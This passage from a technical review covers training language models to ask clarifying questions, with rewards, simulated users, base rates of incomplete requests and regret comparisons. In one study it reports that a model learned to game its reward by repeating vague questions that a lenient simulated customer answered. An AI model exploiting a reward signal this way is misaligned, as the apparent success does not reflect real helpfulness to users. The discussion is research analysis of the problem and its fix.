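Early in training, most of the model's sets of questions failed the non-redundancy check. Once the model learned to avoid redundant questions, its questions became more varied, and answerability and relevance improved more gradually. The coding agent solved 22.4% of tasks without any questions, 24.2% after supervised training alone, and 36.8% after training with the full reward. Removing the answerability score lowered success to 24.4%, presumably because the agent had to work around replies that contained no useful information. The ablations don't include a run without the non-redundancy score.

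The non-redundancy score penalises some of the questions that training on complete tasks would also discourage. In the booking example, it would discourage a model from asking how many people are coming when the request says four. But every report in the reinforcement-learning set had something missing, so the model never practised on a request where the best number of questions is zero. The score is also undefined when the model asks nothing, because it divides by the number of questions. The model asked nothing on one test report, where GPT-5 had asked only questions the user couldn't answer. The researchers think this is a by-product of the reward rather than a learned policy.

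### Questions that work only on a simulated user

The reward for a useful question depends on what the simulated user says in reply. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of an agent that handles retail and airline customers. The model's reward was how much the customer's reply raised the probability the model gave to the customer's true goal, and staying silent earned 0.

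In early runs, the model learned to repeat vague questions such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The simulated customer had instructions to reveal its goal gradually, and it answered each vague question by revealing the next part. This strategy earned high rewards but didn't carry over to harder cases, where the model had to ask for a specific detail. In the booking example, a simulated customer might answer "Anything else?" with "7:30 pm, please", whereas a real diner who forgot to give a time would probably just say no.

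Adding more complete requests to the mix wouldn't have fixed this. Asking about a complete request yields no new information, so the model could have learned to ask its vague question only when a request was incomplete. Its hit rate and selectivity gap would then have looked excellent.

Deng and colleagues instead changed the simulated customer. During training, it answered vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", and gave details only in response to specific, relevant questions. They kept the more cooperative customer for testing. In one example with the stricter customer, asking it to confirm a choice it had already made earned a reward of about −0.05, while asking how it wanted to pay earned +0.65. The trained model intervened 1.3 times per task, down from 4.2 before training. The agent succeeded on 17.8% of tasks with the trained model, 14.9% with the untrained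 model and 15.4% with no questions. These gains are small for a test of 165 tasks.

Success fell to 12.8% when the reward measured only how probable the goal was after the reply, without subtracting how probable it was before. The drop is puzzling because the probability beforehand is the same for every question the model tries at a given point in a conversation, so subtracting the group average should cancel it. The two runs may have scored silence differently, or some of the gap may be noise.

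A simulated user can also be too unreliable to train with. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 3B model as CIGAsk's simulated user, the hit rate fell from 87.3% to 46.2%. They checked eight ambiguous cases by hand. The 3B model's reply matched the user's intended meaning in only one, while a 7B model's matched in all eight. Training with the 7B model gave a hit rate of 85.6%.

### Setting the cost when the model is in use

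In all of these methods, the developer fixes the reward before training, and the threshold doesn't change after training. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead give the model two numbers with each request, a penalty for each question it asks and a penalty for each word it writes. The model can ask, give one answer or give several answers for different interpretations, and its reward is its accuracy minus the penalties. In one version, it first writes which action it expects to earn the highest reward.

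The training method is Reinforced Self-Training, in which the model attempts tasks, learns from the attempts that earned high rewards, and tries again with its updated parameters. In the self-play, one model acts as the user, who knows the intended meaning, and another acts as the assistant. *Don't lie to your friends* (Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues, 2025) had earlier proposed collaborative self-play to teach agents when to rely on memory, use a tool or abstain. Berant and colleagues report that the model's behaviour changes predictably with the stated costs, including costs absent from its training data.

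With the booking rewards and a penalty of 0.1 for asking, such a model should ask when the probability that the time is missing is above 13%, as before. The threshold is 40% at a penalty of 0.3 and 80% at 0.6, and above 0.75 the model should always guess. It should therefore ask about the same incomplete request at some penalties and guess at others. Even if every training task is incomplete, a model that always asks or never asks loses reward at some penalties. The model still needs complete tasks to learn what a complete request looks like.

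The mix still affects the model's estimate of that probability, but a developer who knows how often real requests are incomplete can correct for a mismatch by changing the stated cost. If half of the training tasks were incomplete but only a tenth of real requests are, a stated cost of 0.44 would make the booking model behave as a well-calibrated model would at a stated cost of 0.1. Changing CIGAsk's threshold requires retraining it with a different bonus, which takes about 22 hours on eight H100 GPUs for the 7B model. Retraining also may not move the threshold in the intended direction, since the results for different bonuses were irregular.

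Li and colleagues cite PACIFIC results in which the steerable model asked about 42.9% of ambiguous questions and 20.6% of clear ones, for a d′ of 0.64. CIGAsk had a d′ of 2.8 with the same starting model, Gemma-2-9B. The comparison is probably unfair to the steerable model because it can list several answers instead of asking. Even a version with information on which questions were ambiguous asked about only 43.5% of them.

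## Does the learned threshold still fit when the model is in use?

To correct a model's threshold after training, a developer needs to know how often real requests lack a detail. Published estimates range from about a quarter of requests to almost nine in ten. They differ mostly because researchers count different things, and the highest estimate includes many requests that an assistant could handle without asking.

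### Where the 34% figure comes from

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports that people using a chat interface gave their full instruction only 34% of the time. Taken as a base rate, that would make about two thirds of requests underspecified. The paper credits the figure to *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), and its own conversations were simulated.

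Chang and colleagues had several hundred people answer multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a standard test for language models. Each person answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, and earned $5 plus ten cents per correct answer. They had to send the chatbot at least one message for each of those nine questions, but the researchers didn't tell them what to write.

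A worker who knew how to solve a problem might have asked the chatbot only to do some arithmetic. That message would leave out most of the test question but still contain everything the chatbot needed. But the workers had a complete question on the screen to copy, which ordinary users don't. The figure could therefore be too high or too low as a base rate. It does show that people leave things out even when they have the full text in front of them and a small reason to be thorough.

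### Counting real requests

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, sampled 600 real queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had a language model sort them into three levels. A query was critically underspecified if it lacked something important enough to make a good answer difficult, and slightly underspecified if it lacked something but a good answer was still possible. The model classified more than 23% as critically underspecified, including a request for places to park near 72nd Street. Herlihy and colleagues expect a higher rate among novices, because many OpenAssistant users had experience writing prompts.

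In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) examined the first request in each of 718 real sessions with coding agents and sorted the content into types, such as the problem, the desired behaviour and the steps to reproduce a bug. In 88% of the requests, users stated the problem and little or nothing else. The same was true of only 7% of the tasks in two SWE-bench benchmarks, which developers often use as the fully specified half of a training mix.

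| Figure | Whose requests | What counts as incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | Paid workers with a test question to answer | Some part of the question is missing |
| Over 23% | OpenAssistant users | An important factor is missing, so a good answer is difficult |
| 88% | Users of coding agents, first request only | The request has a problem statement and little else |

The choice of base rate matters because, under the threshold formula, a model fitted to 88% should ask on evidence about 25 times weaker than a model fitted to 23%.

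Kim and colleagues also measured how much the missing information mattered. They rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match the content and casual style of real requests, then tested seven models on both versions. Average success fell from 46.8% to 40.4%. Adding the desired behaviour to a bug report raised success by 8 points, and adding the motivation to a feature request raised it by up to 7. Reproduction steps and details of the user's system made no measurable difference, so a request without them probably doesn't justify a question, even though it looks incomplete.

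Suppose 880 of 1,000 coding requests are this sparse, and 14% of those, about 123, lack something the agent can't work out. If the penalty is 1 for an unneeded question and 3 for a missed gap, asking about every sparse request gives a total penalty of 757, while guessing on all of them gives 369. The 14% is only a rough estimate based on the fall in success, but the example shows why the base rate should count only requests where a question is worth asking, not every request that leaves something out.

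Counting single requests also misses what users do later in the session. The 718 requests come from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of more than 6,000 coding sessions that classifies users by their behavior over a whole session. "Vague requesters" leave tasks underspecified and let the agent decide. The most common type, though, is the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and keeps correcting the agent's work. Such a user may open with one sparse line and supply the details as corrections. A missed gap then leads to a correction instead of a failed task, so the agent should ask this user about a sparse request less often than it would ask someone who leaves it to work alone.

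### A habit that depended on one sentence

Even with the right base rate, a learned threshold may apply only to prompts that resemble the training prompts. The clearest warning comes from a study of abstention, *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, in which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions accurately and decline unanswerable ones. In their main experiments, training raised the share of unanswerable mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B declined from 5.5% to between 74% and 78%.

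They then tested whether the model would reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions even when the prompt didn't tell it to. Half of the training prompts included an instruction to do so, and half did not. When the researchers removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on the unanswerable questions was zero.

They conclude that the ability depended on the instruction. They give no rate for the untrained model on the same test, so it is unclear whether training made the model less cautious on prompts without the instruction or failed to make it more cautious. A failure to learn caution would fit the earlier pattern of models not learning behaviours they rarely try, since this model may never have declined without the instruction.

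In the abstention experiments, Song and colleagues put an instruction to say "I don't know" in every prompt, so the thresholds they measured may hold only when that instruction is present. Evaluations can have the same weakness. The system prompt in *LHAW* told agents that an automatic grader would check their work and to "ask the user for any missing details", so the measured rates of asking are for agents that had just been reminded to ask.

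Wang and colleagues recommend putting the instruction used in training in the system prompt whenever the model is in use. That works for a developer who controls the system prompt, but many companies build products on someone else's model and write their own system prompts. If the training prompts always include "Ask if anything is missing" and a customer's prompt doesn't, the model may stop asking altogether.

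Leaving the line out of some episodes is not enough, since half of Wang and colleagues' prompts already lacked it. The model also has to ask some questions in those episodes. Supervised training first on examples that ask without being told to would probably help. A developer can check by tracking the hit rate for each prompt wording during training.

The instruction also needs to be equally common in complete and incomplete tasks. If it appears in 90% of the incomplete tasks and 10% of the complete ones, its presence alone makes a missing detail nine times more likely, and the model may learn to react to the instruction instead of the request.

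Some sensitivity to wording is desirable, because users differ in how much they mind questions. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents asked something in 78% of the runs where the simulated user wanted to review an action first, and in 16% of the runs where the user told them to act. In the first group, they mostly asked the user to confirm the action. A test should therefore include the instruction, a paraphrase of it, no instruction, and a request to work without interruption. Questions should become rarer when the user asks not to be interrupted, but a sharp drop when there is no instruction would reveal the problem that Wang and colleagues found.

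### Testing a threshold at several base rates

A developer who doesn't know the base rate can still find out how much a wrong estimate would cost. The first step is to measure the hit rate and the unneeded-question rate separately, on underspecified and fully specified tasks. For any base rate b, the two rates then give the expected penalty per request:

penalty = b × c_g × (1 − hit rate) + (1 − b) × c_q × unneeded-question rate

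As before, c_g is the penalty for a missed gap and c_q is the penalty for an unneeded question. A model's regret is its penalty minus the lowest penalty among the candidates at the same base rate. The next table shows the regret over 1,000 requests for three versions of CIGAsk, the method that gives a bonus for asking at the right time, using their measured rates with c_g = 3 and c_q = 1. A zero marks the best choice in each column.

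| Candidate | Hit rate | Unneeded-question rate | b = 5% | b = 14% | b = 23% | b = 50% | b = 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0% | 0% | 0 | 177 | 402 | 1,180 | 2,520 |
| Without the bonus | 17.1% | 3.6% | 9 | 136 | 312 | 941 | 2,073 |
| Without the credit for useful questions | 76.3% | 16.7% | 44 | 0 | 4 | 119 | 526 |
| Full CIGAsk | 87.3% | 26.0% | 116 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 246 |
| Always asks | 100% | 100% | 800 | 617 | 482 | 180 | 0 |

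Four of the five candidates are best at some base rate. If the developer expects between 5% and 23% of requests to be underspecified, the version without the credit is the safest choice, with a regret of at most 44. If the base rate could be any value in the table, full CIGAsk is the safest, with a regret of at most 246.

Small errors in measuring the unneeded-question rate matter most when few requests are underspecified. If 5% are, one extra percentage point on the unneeded-question rate adds 9.5 to the penalty over 1,000 requests, while one point lost from the hit rate adds 1.5. With only 100 complete tasks in the test, a measured unneeded-question rate of 10% has a standard error of 3 points, which is enough to reverse some of the rankings. Most of the benchmarks for asking questions contain few complete tasks or none.

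Reweighting also assumes that each rate stays the same when the model is in use. CIGAsk's rates come from questions about financial reports, and a model might ask more or less often when requests are short and casual, like most of those Kim and colleagues collected.

### Success rates that hide poor questioning

Regret can also cover what happens after the model decides to ask. In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), each test starts with an ambiguous request and a hidden intended meaning. The model questions a simulated user for up to five turns and then commits to an answer.

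The model earns 1 for answering the intended meaning and 0 otherwise, minus penalties for each token it writes and for unhelpful or redundant questions. Ta and colleagues compare this reward with that of a reference planner that has the same possible questions and penalties. They divide the shortfall by how much the planner gains over answering at once. The result, called normalised regret, is 0 when the model matches the planner and 1 when it does no better than answering without a question.

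| Model | Found the intended meaning | Questioning turns | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.659 | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.439 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.658 | 0.58 |
| K2Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.236 | 8.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning on | 73.2% | 1.06 | 0.609 | 0.67 |

Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 succeeded almost equally often, but Llama took nearly twice as many turns and earned a third less reward. Of the 16 model configurations compared, Llama ranked fourth by success and fourteenth by reward. Its normalised regret of 0.97 means that, even after all its questions, it did about as well as if it had answered immediately in the best available way.

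K2Think V2 is a less useful example of poor questioning because its reward mostly reflects how much it writes. Its token penalty averaged 4.58, more than four times the reward for a correct answer. Changing the penalty per token would change its score, and Ta and colleagues note that different applications may need different trade-offs.

The benchmark can't replace the reweighting test because all its requests are ambiguous. It also excludes requests where one meaning clearly dominates, which are the ones where a model should proceed without asking.

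Ta and colleagues also varied how the simulated user replied. When the user was contradictory rather than cooperative, Qwen 3.5 Flash's questioning turns rose from 1.07 to 2.33, but it found the intended meaning less often (67.1%, down from 71.1%). Its reward fell from 0.566 to 0.400. Llama 4 Maverick also asked more, but its success rate barely changed.

Imperfect replies raise the threshold, because a question is worth less if the answer doesn't help. If s is the probability that the reply supplies the missing detail, the earlier rule for when asking pays becomes

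p > c / (s × a × (1 − g))

where, as before, c is the penalty for a question, a the chance of completing the task with every detail and g the chance of a correct guess. In the booking example, the threshold rises from 13% to 27% if users supply the detail only half the time.

*PersonaCUABench* suggests that asking for a detail can work much less well than having it from the start. On tasks that involved finding information, agents met 10 of the 33 omitted requirements they had asked about (30%). When the original request included the same requirements, agents met 61%. The sample is small, but a threshold fitted to a simulated user who always answers clearly is probably too low for real users.

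### Moving the decision out of the model

A developer can also leave the model's threshold unchanged and have a separate component decide when to ask. The two-agent system in *Ask or Assume?* does this with one agent that only looks for missing information. The system solved 69.40% of tasks, against 61.20% for a single agent. If Edwards and Schuster ran all 500 tasks, that is 41 more solved without any training. They report that the system asked less on simple tasks and more on complex ones, and performed nearly as well as agents given the full instructions.

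However, the detector is itself a language model deciding whether something is missing, so its threshold is still implicit. *CONTRA* argues that *Ask or Assume?* often misses necessary questions for this reason. Its system first generates a broad set of possible questions, then keeps the ones that matter. With the same limit of five questions, it had a higher F1 score, which combines the share of needed questions an agent asks with the share of its questions that are needed. It scored higher with all four coding agents tested, including ones built on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

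Other designs let developers adjust the threshold directly. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) describes a coding assistant with a trained classifier that judges whether a request is clear. The assistant writes the code for clear requests, and a second trained model asks a question about unclear ones. If a classifier like this gives a probability, its developer can apply the base-rate correction described earlier without retraining the assistant. The prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* lets a developer change the threshold by editing one number.

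Herlihy and colleagues keep the model frozen and use past conversations to learn which of several prompts to give it at each point. One of these prompts encourages the model to ask questions. In simulated recommendation tasks, this improved results on underspecified queries but made little difference on more complete ones.

A separate classifier that reads only the request can't detect gaps that appear during the work. For example, an agent may not discover that two configuration files conflict until it opens them. The model doing the work therefore still needs to ask questions sometimes, and if both it and the classifier ask freely, the user gets questions from each.

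### Current models and published rules

The advice on asking in OpenAI's Model Spec, described earlier, indicates which mistakes are serious but sets no threshold, and a developer couldn't work out a training mix from it.

*PersonaCUABench* gives some evidence of how often current models ask for clarification. On information tasks, where users most often left requirements out, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model asked in more than 5%. Across all models and both kinds of task, 24% of the 609 questions were about something the user had omitted, 53% about something already stated, and 23% about something the task didn't require. Some of the questions about stated requirements were probably confirmations that users wanted, since agents asked most often when a user had requested a review. These rates measure only behaviour,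 so they can't show whether Astra asks more than Opus because of its training mix, its reward or something else in its training.
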